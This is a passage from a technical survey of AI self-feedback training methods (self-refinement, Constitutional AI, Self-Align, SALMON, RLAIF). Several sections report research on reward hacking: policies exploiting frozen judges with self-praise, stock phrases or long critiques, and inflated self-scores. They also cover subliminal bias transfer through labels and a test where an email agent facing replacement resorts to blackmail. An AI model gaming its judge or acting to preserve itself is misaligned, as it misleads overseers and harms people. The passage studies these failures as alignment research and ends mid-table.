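Even on matters of style, a model's scores for its own revisions can mislead. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested such a loop on 23 college application essays, with one model as both judge and author. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay against a written rubric and gave advice, and the author rewrote it. Human annotators scored every version by the same rubric without seeing the others.

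With GPT-3.5 as both author and judge, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones, and human scores fell in the last round. People agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but depth, detail and style leveled off or got worse. This is reward hacking without training, because the weights stay fixed and the optimization happens through the author's rewriting.

Pan and colleagues suspect that judge and author share blind spots because they are the same model, but their controls suggest that using the same model isn't enough to inflate the scores. When the model scored each essay alone, without the history of advice and rewrites, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between model and human scores also became statistically insignificant when judge and author saw different amounts of the history. Shared history therefore seems to matter more than shared weights, at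 least for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's scores were inflated too, but human ratings of its later essays also rose.

### Models trained by reinforcement learning

The models in the 2023 dispute had little training in checking their own work. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write long chains of reasoning in which they often reconsider an answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured the effect of this reconsideration in eight reasoning models. Four were trained with reinforcement learning and four by imitating other models' reasoning. Another language model marked each point where an answer appeared, and a program checked whether that answer was right.

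More than 90% of the reconsiderations left the answer unchanged, and in most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. These figures exclude mistakes a model caught before giving its first answer. Separately, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary models on reasoning that contained either one answer or six successive ones. Training on six answers gave 4.05 points more accuracy than training on one, with 3.75 points coming from better first answers and only 0.3 from later correction. So a model can benefit from training on text with many self-checks without getting much better at correcting itself.

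Other tests point the same way. *EDGE-GRPO* (2025) asked models to reconsider each wrong answer, and for most models fewer than 5% of the new answers were right. Two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output reflected more often and more effectively. *FoE* (2026), short for "forest of errors", found that models trained by reinforcement learning remove very few of their errors by reflection. When the researchers added a hint to a model's later attempts at a problem that something was wrong, the model often appeared to correct the error without doing so, or refused to correct it. The difficulty extends beyond mathematics. *RefineBench* (2025) used checklists to grade answers to 1,000 problems in 11 fields, and most models improved little over five rounds of revision. Reasoning models kept revising aspects they had already addressed and had trouble identifying what they had missed, since they could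 not see the checklist.

Self-correction works better when answers are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five recent models review their own answers without outside help. Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems are hard to solve but easy to check, because a model can test each part of the formula in turn. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of all questions on which the review changed a wrong answer to a right one, or a right answer to a wrong one.

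| Model | SAT: fixed | SAT: spoiled | BBEH, multiple choice: fixed | BBEH, multiple choice: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 | 2.1 | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 | 0.4 | 15.5 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 3.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

On SAT, every model improved and changed almost no correct answers to wrong ones. On BBEH multiple choice, two models lost about as much as they gained. Gemini 3 Pro Preview started at 97% on SAT and 84% on BBEH, so it had less room to improve, and Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models may already correct themselves before answering. The study compared two passes with one, so Huang's objection about extra compute still applies. But the results do rule out the claim that models can never correct themselves unaided.

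Researchers can also train the critique itself. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) describes a method that fine-tunes a model on its own critiques and then rewards good reflection. Both accuracy and self-correction improved. The method needs no human annotation of critiques, but it uses known answers to decide which critiques to keep, as STaR does with rationales.

### How a refined answer becomes training data

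Self-Refine's improvements outlast the conversation only if someone fine-tunes the model on the result. The simplest way is to keep the prompt $x$ and the final version $y_T$, delete the drafts and feedback, and minimize $-\log \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x)$. The model originally wrote $y_T$ with the drafts and feedback in its context, and it now learns to write it from the prompt alone. STaR does something similar when it removes the hint from a rationalized example. The critique affects training only through its influence on $y_T$, since it doesn't appear in the loss. If the revisions made answers worse, as they did for GPT-4 on GSM8K, training would teach the model the worse answers.

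Constitutional AI trains on revised answers in this way, with written principles to guide the critiques. Another method is to train on preference pairs in which the refined answer wins and the first draft loses. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in *Evolving LLMs' Self-Refinement Capability via Iterative Preference Optimization*. The model answered each prompt and rewrote its answer three times. They used a fixed rule to label the fourth version better than the first, without comparing the two. Training then combined the DPO loss with a second loss that rewards successful rewriting.

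The rule works only if rewriting improves the answer, and for small models it often doesn't. When Zeng and colleagues asked three ordinary chat models to refine their answers, a separate reward model scored the later versions lower. So they first used existing preference data to train their own model to improve on rejected answers. After that, the reward model's scores matched the rule on more than 60% of the pairs.

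Two rounds of this training raised the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison with a reference model's answers, from 19.1% to 28.4%. When the reward model, rather than the rule, chose the winners and losers, the score reached 45.0%. These figures are for answers without refinement at test time.

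## Constitutional AI: written principles in place of human harm labels

Bai and colleagues published Constitutional AI in December 2022. The method uses a model's critiques to produce training data, and then uses a language model's choices between responses to produce a reward. It replaces human labels for harm with a constitution, a short list of written principles, but keeps human labels for helpfulness. Bai and colleagues chose the word "constitution" because, in their view, every developer of a general AI system picks principles to govern it, even if they stay hidden.

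Constitutional AI starts with a model that RLHF has trained only to be helpful. The model follows instructions well, including harmful ones, so it can write both the harmful responses and the corrections.

### The first stage: critique and revision

1. The helpful model answers a red-team prompt, which is one designed to draw out harmful content. In the paper's example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack.
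2. The researchers' program draws one of 16 principles at random. Each principle consists of a request for a critique and a request for a revision. Here the first request asks how the response is harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. The model writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
3. The second request asks the model to remove all such content. The new response advises strongly against the hacking and warns of legal trouble.
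4. The revision takes the place of the original response, and the model repeats steps 2 and 3 with a newly drawn principle until it has written four revisions.
5. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the prompts and all four revisions, leaving out the critiques. To keep the new model helpful, they add two of the helpful model's responses to each of 135,296 ordinary prompts.

This produced more than 730,000 revisions from 182,831 red-team prompts. Fine-tuning on these revisions started again from pretrained weights, as in STaR, rather than from the model that wrote them.

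The loop resembles Self-Refine, except that the standard changes from round to round. Many principles describe harm in general terms, while others concern whether a response suits young children or sounds like a sensitive friend or therapist. The paper follows one response, to a question about stealing from a grocery store, through all four rounds. The first revision already condemned theft and suggested food banks, and the second critique described it as perfect. According to the third critique, the condemnation should have been stronger, and that round's revision ended with a plea to the user not to commit a crime. The fourth critique was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, so the last revision no longer mentioned the law. Across their samples, Bai and colleagues also found that the first revision usually removed most of the harm and later ones changed little.

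"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" scored the model's revisions with a preference model trained on human labels. The harmlessness score rose with each revision and the helpfulness score fell. The paper advises caution in interpreting these scores, which become less reliable as they get higher.

### How much the critiques and principles contributed

To find out whether the critiques were necessary, Bai and colleagues had models revise responses without writing a critique first. Small models produced less harmful revisions when they wrote a critique, but for large models it made almost no difference. The researchers also read samples from their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, and found that its critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were still less harmful than the original responses.

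A capable model can probably revise without a critique because the revision request already lists what to remove. Huang and colleagues later found something similar in Self-Refine, where a clearer first prompt did better than the feedback loop. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques anyway, partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. That benefit is doubtful because a good revision can follow a wrong critique, which can't be what produced the improvement.

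The number of principles also had little effect on the harmlessness scores. Bai and colleagues expected a longer list to help in the second stage by producing more varied responses, but they did not measure this. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues tried a constitution with a single general principle. The largest models generalized from it and became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in goals such as power. More detailed principles still gave finer control over particular kinds of harm.

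### The second stage: a language model picks the winner

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the policy sometimes gives, and a model that goes along with every harmful request offers little to strengthen. The first stage solves that problem by moving the model toward harmless responses. The second stage then follows RLHF, with a language model in the labeler's place:

1. The fine-tuned model from the first stage writes two responses to each red-team prompt.
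2. A feedback model reads the conversation, the two responses, marked (A) and (B), and one principle drawn from a second list of 16. One of these asks which response a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.
3. The researchers take the probabilities that the feedback model assigns to the answers "(A)" and "(B)" and scale them to add up to one. These probabilities are the label.
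4. They train a preference model on 182,831 of these comparisons, mixed with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the fine-tuned model against the preference model's scores.

Lambert credits the paper with introducing the term RLAIF and recalls that people were unsure how Constitutional AI and AI feedback were related because the title names both. Constitutional AI started the wider family of RLAIF methods.

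A separate feedback model, usually a pretrained one without further training, made the comparisons before reinforcement learning began, so the policy did not reward itself. The preference model then stayed fixed while the policy changed. Bai and colleagues suggested updating the preference model with new AI feedback as the policy's responses shifted, but left that for future work.

The researchers had first checked whether a language model could do the labeler's job. They used 438 pairs of responses and had already decided which response in each pair was more helpful, honest or harmless. About half were new, harder pairs, including some with one evasive response and one that was both harmless and helpful. Preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels did better than pretrained models answering the same questions as multiple choice. The gap was smaller for larger models,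 and smaller still when those models reasoned in writing before choosing. The researchers expected from this trend that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match the preference models.

### Soft, hard and clamped labels

A human comparison gives a hard label, in which one response wins and the other loses. The feedback model's probabilities give a soft label, such as 70% for A and 30% for B. Let $p$ be the probability for A, and let $\Delta = r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)$ be the gap between the preference model's scores for the two responses. The Bradley-Terry loss then has one term for each possible winner:

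$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $\sigma(\Delta) - p$, so the loss is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, or $\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The best gap is 0.85 for a label of 0.7 and 4.60 for a label of 0.99. For a hard label of 1, no gap minimizes the loss, as in the DPO example.

Soft labels worked much better than hard ones. Bai and colleagues think this is because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning choices it made with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time.

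This advantage disappeared when the feedback model reasoned before choosing. The researchers used the helpful RLHF model as the judge here because it wrote better reasoning than a pretrained model. The reasoning usually ended with an explicit choice, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Clamping the probabilities to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, but 40% to 60% worked better, and the researchers used that range for their main results.

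Clamping turns a label of 0.99 into 0.6, which shrinks the gap in the formula from 4.60 to 0.41. If the reference model gives each of the two responses half the time and $\beta$ is 1, the exact solution for the best policy raises the preferred response's share to 99% with the original label, but only to 60% with the clamped one. Clamping therefore restrains the policy much as a larger $\beta$ would, but only on pairs where the judge was confident. Since almost every label was already near 0 or 1, a clamped label conveys little more than which response the judge preferred.

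### What people still supplied

Bai and colleagues removed human labels for harm, but people still supplied a large part of the data. The table counts the main items.

| Item | From people | From language models |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team prompts | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Helpfulness prompts | 135,296 | 0 |
| Extra prompts for reinforcement learning | 0 | 965,442 |
| Comparisons for harmlessness | 0 | 182,831 |
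| Comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | 0 |
| Principles, both stages | 32 | 0 |

People made 43% of the comparisons used to train the reward model. Their comparisons, which judged helpfulness, were also used earlier to train the model that wrote the first responses, critiques and revisions. The method therefore started from a model already trained with RLHF.

The researchers also wrote few-shot examples for both stages. Without these examples, the model sometimes wrote a critique when it was supposed to write a revision. The researchers chose the principles in what they call a fairly ad hoc way and thought a wider group should revise them. Anthropic later trained its released model, Claude, with an updated list, according to the company's *Claude's Constitution*. There was no answer check, and people decided when to stop training.

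### Results against human feedback

Crowdworkers chatted with two models at once and picked the better response at each turn. Bai and colleagues converted the resulting 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness into Elo ratings for 24 versions of their models.

After the first stage alone, the constitutional model was more harmless than the helpful-only model but less harmless than a model trained with RLHF on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was less helpful than either. After reinforcement learning, it was more harmless than both, and more harmless than the RLHF models at the same level of helpfulness. Having the feedback model reason before choosing made the policy slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

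Bai and colleagues also report that the constitutional model was almost never evasive. When asked about the best career path for a woman, it gave advice, while the model trained on human harm labels declined to respond.

However, the setup of the comparison favored the constitutional model. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers comparing the models to prefer a thoughtful response over an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The principles reflected this goal, but the human harm labels came from an earlier period when crowdworkers had often rewarded evasion. The RLHF models also had not been through the critique-and-revision stage, so the two policies started from different points. The result therefore does not show that a language model judges harm as well as people who follow the same instructions. Google researchers later tested that question more directly.

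Bai and colleagues also scored harmfulness without comparing models. They had a language model predict the harmfulness rating, from 0 to 4, that crowdworkers would give a conversation, and applied it to 256 responses to each of 64 red-team prompts. By this score, the helpful-only model became more harmful during training, while the constitutional models and the model trained on human harm labels became less harmful. The researchers warn that different crowdworkers may have used the scale differently.

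### Over-training

With too much reinforcement learning, the constitutional models exploited the preference model. Some became overly harsh toward people who asked harmful questions, and others added the same comforting phrases to most of their responses. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model rejected the idea at length and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Such a phrase might improve a single response, but the policy learned to overuse it because the fixed preference model kept rewarding it.

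The researchers noticed this by reading the responses, and part of their remedy was to rewrite the principles. Several of the 16 steer the feedback model away from preachy, condescending or accusatory responses, so its standard partly reflected faults that people had found in earlier policies. The researchers also found that drawing a different principle for each comparison made the preference model's scores more robust than using one principle throughout.

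### Replications in small open models

Later experiments applied the method to much smaller models, with mixed results. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) used Mistral 7B Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters and few safeguards, to write, criticize and revise responses. The team then fine-tuned the base version of Mistral on ordinary chat data and half of the revisions. They turned the other half into preference pairs for DPO, always marking the revision as better than the original without having a judge compare them. This step relied on the assumption that revision improves a response, as did the fixed rule that Zeng and colleagues later used.

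The resulting model avoided undesirable content on all ten test prompts, compared with five for a baseline without the constitutional data. When the user added a well-known "jailbreak", a text telling the model to ignore its rules, it did so on five prompts and the baseline on one. The model scored the same with and without the DPO step. Ten prompts are too few to measure safety precisely, but the difference between ten and five is probably not due to chance. Helpfulness did not suffer. Adding some of the constitutional data raised the score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to two-part questions out of ten, from about 6.25 to 6.38. Hugging Face attributes this increase to the strength of the model that wrote the revisions.

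The team also rewrote two principles to ask for sarcasm and humor. The tone changed as intended, but the content wasn't always safe. When a user asked whether morning or night was better for robbing a convenience store, the model mocked the user and then recommended night, when fewer people are around.

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, ran both stages on Llama 3-8B, with the much stronger GPT-4o choosing between responses. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. The average MT-Bench score also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46, mostly because answers to the second part of each question got worse. The final model also tended to repeat its closing lines, such as wishing the user a great day. Zhang traced this to the first stage, where many revisions ended in strings of repeated emojis.

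The experiment gives little support for Zhang's conclusion that self-improvement emerges only in larger models, since it tested only one model and the fault came from uncleaned data. Hugging Face's slightly smaller model showed no comparable loss of helpfulness, although its team had used few-shot examples to keep unwanted text out of the revisions.

A third experiment tested critique and revision without any training. Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, took four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and disabled refusals by removing one direction from their internal activations. They gave each model 90 harmful prompts. Revision greatly reduced harm in the two models built on Llama, especially the one trained on DeepSeek-R1's output to reason. It did little for Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. Those two models' critiques often missed the harm, and some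 suggested ways to improve the harmful response.

Chacón Menke and Phan attribute the difference to architecture and reasoning ability, but their procedure may have caused some of it. Disabling refusals lowered Qwen2.5's score on a test of everyday moral judgment from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to chance, while the Llama-based models lost less than one point. Qwen2.5 could still classify harmful situations in a multiple-choice test. Saunders and colleagues had found a similar gap at OpenAI, where models picked out flawed summaries better than they could explain the flaws. If this holds more widely, a small model may be better at judging in the second stage, where it only chooses A or B, than at writing critiques in the first.

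### Self-Align and SALMON: removing more of the human labels

Bai and colleagues expected that a pretrained model with enough prompting could become helpful without human labels too, but did not try it. Sun, Shen and colleagues, from the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and several universities, tried it the following year in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023). For their method, Self-Align, they started with LLaMA-65b, a pretrained model, and used fewer than 300 lines of human writing: 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and 5 worked examples.

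In Self-Align, the model reads the principles before it responds instead of after. It invents new prompts from the seeds. For each prompt, it reads all 16 principles and the worked examples, writes down which principles apply, and answers. Asked who will be president in 2025, the model writes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and cites the rules on helpfulness, candor and dated knowledge. Fine-tuning then uses the answers without the principles or the written thoughts. A last round of fine-tuning makes the model's answers longer. The method uses no critique, preference labels or reinforcement learning.

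The resulting model, Dromedary, picked the more harmless of two responses 91% of the time, compared with 71% for LLaMA-65b and 95% for ChatGPT. When GPT-4 judged open-ended answers, Dromedary beat text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model, but lost to ChatGPT. Dromedary sometimes violated its principles by making up information.

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) then added reinforcement learning in *SALMON*. They trained LLaMA-2-70b with Self-Align and had the resulting model compare pairs of its own responses under written principles. Because language models often favor one position, they ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results. They used these labels to train a reward model that takes the principles as input along with the response, so they could change what it rewarded by editing the principles, without collecting new data. As in Constitutional AI, the reward model's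 weights stayed fixed while the policy trained.

In early runs, the policy gave general advice instead of solutions, praised its own answers and added unnecessary lessons, so the researchers wrote a new principle against each behavior. They also measured how well several judges predicted human preferences in Anthropic's data. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, where 50 is chance. For the last column, the researchers added a sentence of self-praise to mislead the judge.

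| Judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Helpfulness, with self-praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Align model, asked for the more helpful response | 68.4 | 44.2 | 20.0 |
| Self-Align model, asked for the more harmless response | 67.2 | 54.3 | 19.1 |
| Reward model before training on the AI labels | 71.8 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
| Finished reward model, helpfulness principles | 72.1 | 64.1 | 17.3 |
| Finished reward model, harmlessness principles | 59.2 | 71.2 | 15.0 |
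| Finished reward model, principles against the three habits | 69.8 | 66.9 | 89.8 |

Adding one sentence made the finished reward model choose wrongly more than 80% of the time, unless a principle included a warning. The model that supplied the AI labels had the same weakness, and training on those labels seems to have made it worse in the reward model.

The third row also undermines the claim that the method needs no human preferences. Sun and colleagues list zero preference annotations and say that AI feedback can fully replace human feedback. But before training the reward model on AI labels, they trained it on 160,000 human preferences from Anthropic and another 160,000 comparisons from a Stanford dataset. After this first stage, the reward model had already reached nearly all of its final accuracy on the first two tests. The Self-Align model that produced the AI labels did little better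 than chance on harmlessness.

The final model, Dromedary-2, scored 7.37 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.88 for LLaMA-2-Chat, which Meta had trained on more than 1.4 million human preferences. Before reinforcement learning, Dromedary-2 had already scored 6.91. On AlpacaEval, another test graded by GPT-4, LLaMA-2-Chat did better. GPT-4 preferred its answers to a reference model's 92.7% of the time, compared with 88.3% for Dromedary-2.

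### A model that writes its own safety tasks

By 2026, models were capable enough to write the prompts and detailed grading criteria as well. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 3.6-27B a written specification of good behavior, adapted partly from Anthropic's constitution, and a short list of subject areas and threats. The model used these to write pairs of dilemmas that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether someone has given permission. For each dilemma, it wrote a rubric, a list of specific points to check. The same model then graded responses against both the rubric and the specification, and the reward was the product of the two scores.

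In one test, an AI agent that manages email is at risk of being replaced, and the test measures how often it resorts to blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die. Reinforcement learning with this reward reduced the rate from 79.1% to 9.0%. Fine-tuning on the model's own best-graded responses reduced it further, to 3.8%. Both versions did better than a baseline built on Constitutional AI's critique-and-revision stage. That baseline also used simpler prompts, written without the specification, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the critiques.

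The general principles were not enough on their own. When Zhang and colleagues used only the specification score as the reward, the model became more likely to carry out harmful requests with software tools, and its harm score rose from 22.6 to 26.7. Rubrics alone lowered the harm score to 16.1 but did little to stop the email agent's misconduct.

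## RLAIF at Google: replacing the human labeller, then the reward model

Constitutional AI changed several things at once, so its results couldn't show whether a language model's labels are as good as human ones. Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024; first released in September 2023) tested this by running the same pipeline twice, once with human labels and once with a language model's.

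The experiments covered summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless ones. The policy and the reward models were all versions of PaLM 2 XS ("extra-small"). The AI labels came from the much larger PaLM 2 L, which had been trained to follow instructions, but without reinforcement learning. The human labels came from existing OpenAI and Anthropic datasets. The baseline was the fine-tuned policy before reinforcement learning.

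### How the model labels a pair

For summaries, labeling a pair takes four steps:

1. The labeler reads instructions much like those for human labelers, which define coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The post and two summaries follow.
2. It writes an explanation of which summary is better.
3. The researchers add this explanation to the prompt, followed by "Preferred Summary=", and turn the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token into a label, as Bai and colleagues had done with "(A)" and "(B)".
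4. They repeat the process with the summaries in the opposite order and average the two results.

The last step corrects for position bias, a tendency to prefer a response because it comes first or second. When shown each pair in both orders, PaLM 2 L chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and PaLM 2 XS did so for 56%. In those cases, PaLM 2 L nearly always chose the first summary and PaLM 2 XS the second.

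If the labeler gives summary A a probability of 90% when A comes first and 30% when it comes second, the average of 60% becomes a soft label. A labeler that always gave the first summary 95% would give A 95% in one order and 5% in the other. The average would be 50%, and the reward model would learn to score the two summaries equally. Bai and colleagues had clamped their labels because written reasoning pushed them toward 0 or 1. Averaging softens such labels only when the two orders disagree.

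Lee and colleagues chose each task's prompt by how often the model's labels matched human ones. Asking for reasoning usually helped on summaries, but worked examples did not, and including eight cut agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. The best prompts reached 78.0% agreement for summaries, 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness. The paper compares the 78.0% with agreement of 73% to 77% among people on the same dataset. This favors the model, because the model was tested only on pairs on which the human labeler was highly confident. Human labels still played a part in RLAIF, since the researchers used 3,000 to 4,000 labeled pairs per task to choose the prompt.

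### What human raters preferred

Three people rated each set of responses, ranking them for the first two tasks and judging each one separately for harmlessness. Both kinds of training made summaries longer, and length can sway raters, so the researchers also estimated the results for responses of equal length. The table gives percentages.

| Measure | Raw | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to baseline | 71 | 59 |
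| Summaries: RLHF preferred to baseline | 73 | 61 |
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50 | 47 |
| Helpfulness: RLAIF preferred to baseline | 63 | 61 |
| Helpfulness: RLHF preferred to baseline | 64 | 61 |
| Helpfulness: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 52 | 50 |
| Harmless responses: baseline | 64 | 64 |
| Harmless responses: RLHF | 76 | 78 |
| Harmless responses: RLAIF | 88 | 91 |

On the first two tasks, the differences between RLAIF and RLHF were not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67.

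The policies were equally good even though the reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less well. On summaries, their accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 79.3% for the model trained on human labels. Part of that gap arises because the test labels came from the same source as the human training labels. Reward model accuracy also did not predict which policy people would prefer when the researchers trained two policies on AI labels from different prompts. People chose the one with the less accurate reward model 59% of the time.

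RLAIF's 12-point lead on harmlessness is harder to interpret because the human and AI labelers had different instructions, even though the pipeline was the same. Anthropic's crowdworkers had made the human labels for an earlier project, while Google asked its AI labeler directly which response was more harmful. Some of the lead may come from that question more closely matching what Google's raters were looking for.

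Combining human and AI labels brought no gain. A summarization policy trained with both beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and this difference wasn't significant either. Lee and colleagues suggest that other arrangements might work, such as starting with AI feedback and refining with human labels.

### A labeler no larger than the policy

PaLM 2 L was much larger than the policy, so RLAIF might have worked only because it passed a strong model's knowledge to a weak one. Lee and colleagues describe training a reward model on AI labels as a form of distillation. To test this, they replaced the labeler with PaLM 2 XS for summarization. People preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 68% of the time, which was not significantly lower than the 71% with PaLM 2 L. Both figures were 59% after adjusting for length.

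This is surprising, since the small labeler agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs. Averaging over both orders of the responses probably explains part of the result. If the labeler chooses by position, averaging produces a label near 50%, which does little harm. The reward model can still learn from the pairs where the labeler's choice depended on the content.

The test shows that RLAIF doesn't need a labeller larger than the policy. It isn't quite self-improvement, though, because the labeller was a general instruction-following model, while the policy had been fine-tuned on Reddit summaries.

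### Direct RLAIF: scoring without a reward model

A reward model learns from responses that the policy gave before reinforcement learning, so its scores become less reliable as the policy changes. Lee and colleagues call such a model "stale". Bai and colleagues had suggested training a new one on recent responses, which would help but takes time.

Their alternative, direct RLAIF (d-RLAIF), drops the reward model. During training, a language model reads each response and rates it from 1 to 10, where 10 means a perfect summary or a perfectly helpful reply. The researchers take the probability $P(i \mid x,y)$ that the judge assigns to each score $i$, scaled so that the ten add up to one, and compute the average:

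$$s(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid x,y)$$

They then rescale the result to run from −1 to 1. Suppose the judge gives one response a 20% chance of a 6, 50% of a 7 and 30% of an 8. Its score is $0.2 \times 6 + 0.5 \times 7 + 0.3 \times 8 = 7.1$, or 0.36 after linear rescaling. Another response has a 40% chance of a 6, 50% of a 7 and 10% of an 8, so it scores 6.7, or 0.27. The most likely rating is 7 for both, so using that rating alone would give them the same score.

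With PaLM 2 XS as the judge during training, people preferred the d-RLAIF summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time. They preferred them to summaries from the policy trained with the same-size labeler 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. Lee and colleagues credit both fresher scores and the absence of a reward model, which might lose information. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, or rule out an effect from the switch from comparisons to ratings.

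On helpfulness, d-RLAIF beat the baseline 66% of the time. Here the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, meaning the same saved set of weights, and the paper calls this "strict" self-improvement. With $\theta_0$ for those weights and $\tilde s$ for the rescaled score, the objective is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\beta)\,\tilde s_{\theta_0}(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\theta_0}\big), \qquad \beta = 0.05$$

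The initial model supplies both the reward and the reference policy, and training changes only $\theta$, so the policy and its judge are different models after the first update. Self-Rewarding Language Models later updated the judge along with the policy. The gain in helpfulness shows that the initial model could identify replies better than those it usually wrote.

People still supplied the conversations used as prompts, the wording of the scoring prompt and the model's earlier instruction training. They also chose which checkpoint to keep. The researchers took four high-scoring checkpoints from each run, had a language model compare their responses with the baseline's, and read about a dozen examples themselves.

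### A fresh judge can still be fooled

A policy can learn to exploit the mistakes of a frozen language model that judges it, even though the judge can't go stale in the way a reward model does. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) showed this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using competition-style mathematics problems. The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge voted eight times on whether each answer was correct, and the share of yes votes was the reward. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

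Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising, because the judge accepted more and more wrong answers. Training against the answer key reached 77.3%.

Kenton and colleagues then had the same policy play a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong and earned whatever reward the solver lost. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up for much longer. But in early runs the critic learned to write very long critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored them. The method worked only after the researchers limited critiques to 150 words.

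### Biases that pass from judge to policy

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* warns that AI feedback can transfer a labeler's biases to the policy and amplify them. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a bias as a fixed term added to the true reward, for example a bonus for long or confident answers. In this report's notation, $r_{\mathrm{AI}}(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + \delta(x,y)$. Using this biased reward in the exact solution for the best policy multiplies each response's weight by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If long answers get an undeserved bonus of 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the policy's odds of giving a long answer instead of an equally good short one rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4.

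*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that language-model judges also favor models trained on data from a model related to the judge, such as an earlier version or a member of the same family. Google's labeler and policy were both PaLM 2 models, but people made the final comparisons, so this bias could not have inflated the published win rates.

A judge model can pass some traits to another model through preference labels on unrelated text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026) had a model with 7 billion parameters write several sequences of numbers in response to each prompt. A second copy, prompted to love a particular animal, judged them. Each sequence was scored by how much more likely it was under the animal prompt than under a neutral one, and the highest and lowest scorers became the winner and loser. Training on these pairs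 made the first model more likely to name that animal as its favorite, and swapping winners and losers made it less likely. In some cases a second round strengthened the effect. Unlike ordinary labeling, though, this method isolates the judge's bias by subtracting a neutral judge's score.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used the judge's full score during reinforcement learning instead. Their small models wrote made-up syllables or numbers, and the reward was the likelihood the judge assigned to that text. The models' preferences shifted toward the animal the judge preferred in 17 of 48 setups, but the effects were small and rarely changed the models' sampled answers. Judges that preferred rude or harsh answers also shifted some models' preferences in that direction.

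All 17 cases used a judge built from the policy's own starting model. Kim and Choi detected no such transfer with larger judges or judges from another model family. A judge that shares the policy's starting weights, as in strict d-RLAIF, may therefore pass on hidden traits more easily if its prompt or further training has given it any. Nobody has shown this for ratings from 1 to 10.

### Where human labels help most

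Later work suggests that mixing in human labels can help if they are used for the right pairs. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels and looked for pairs where its scores contradicted those labels or only weakly supported them. They used human labels for many of these pairs, gave the human labels extra weight and retrained the reward model, repeating the process several times. Human labels covered 6% of the dialogue data and 7% of the summaries. The final reward model then labeled the whole dataset for DPO. The table shows the resulting policies' win rates against a fine-tuned baseline, in percent.

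| Source of labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
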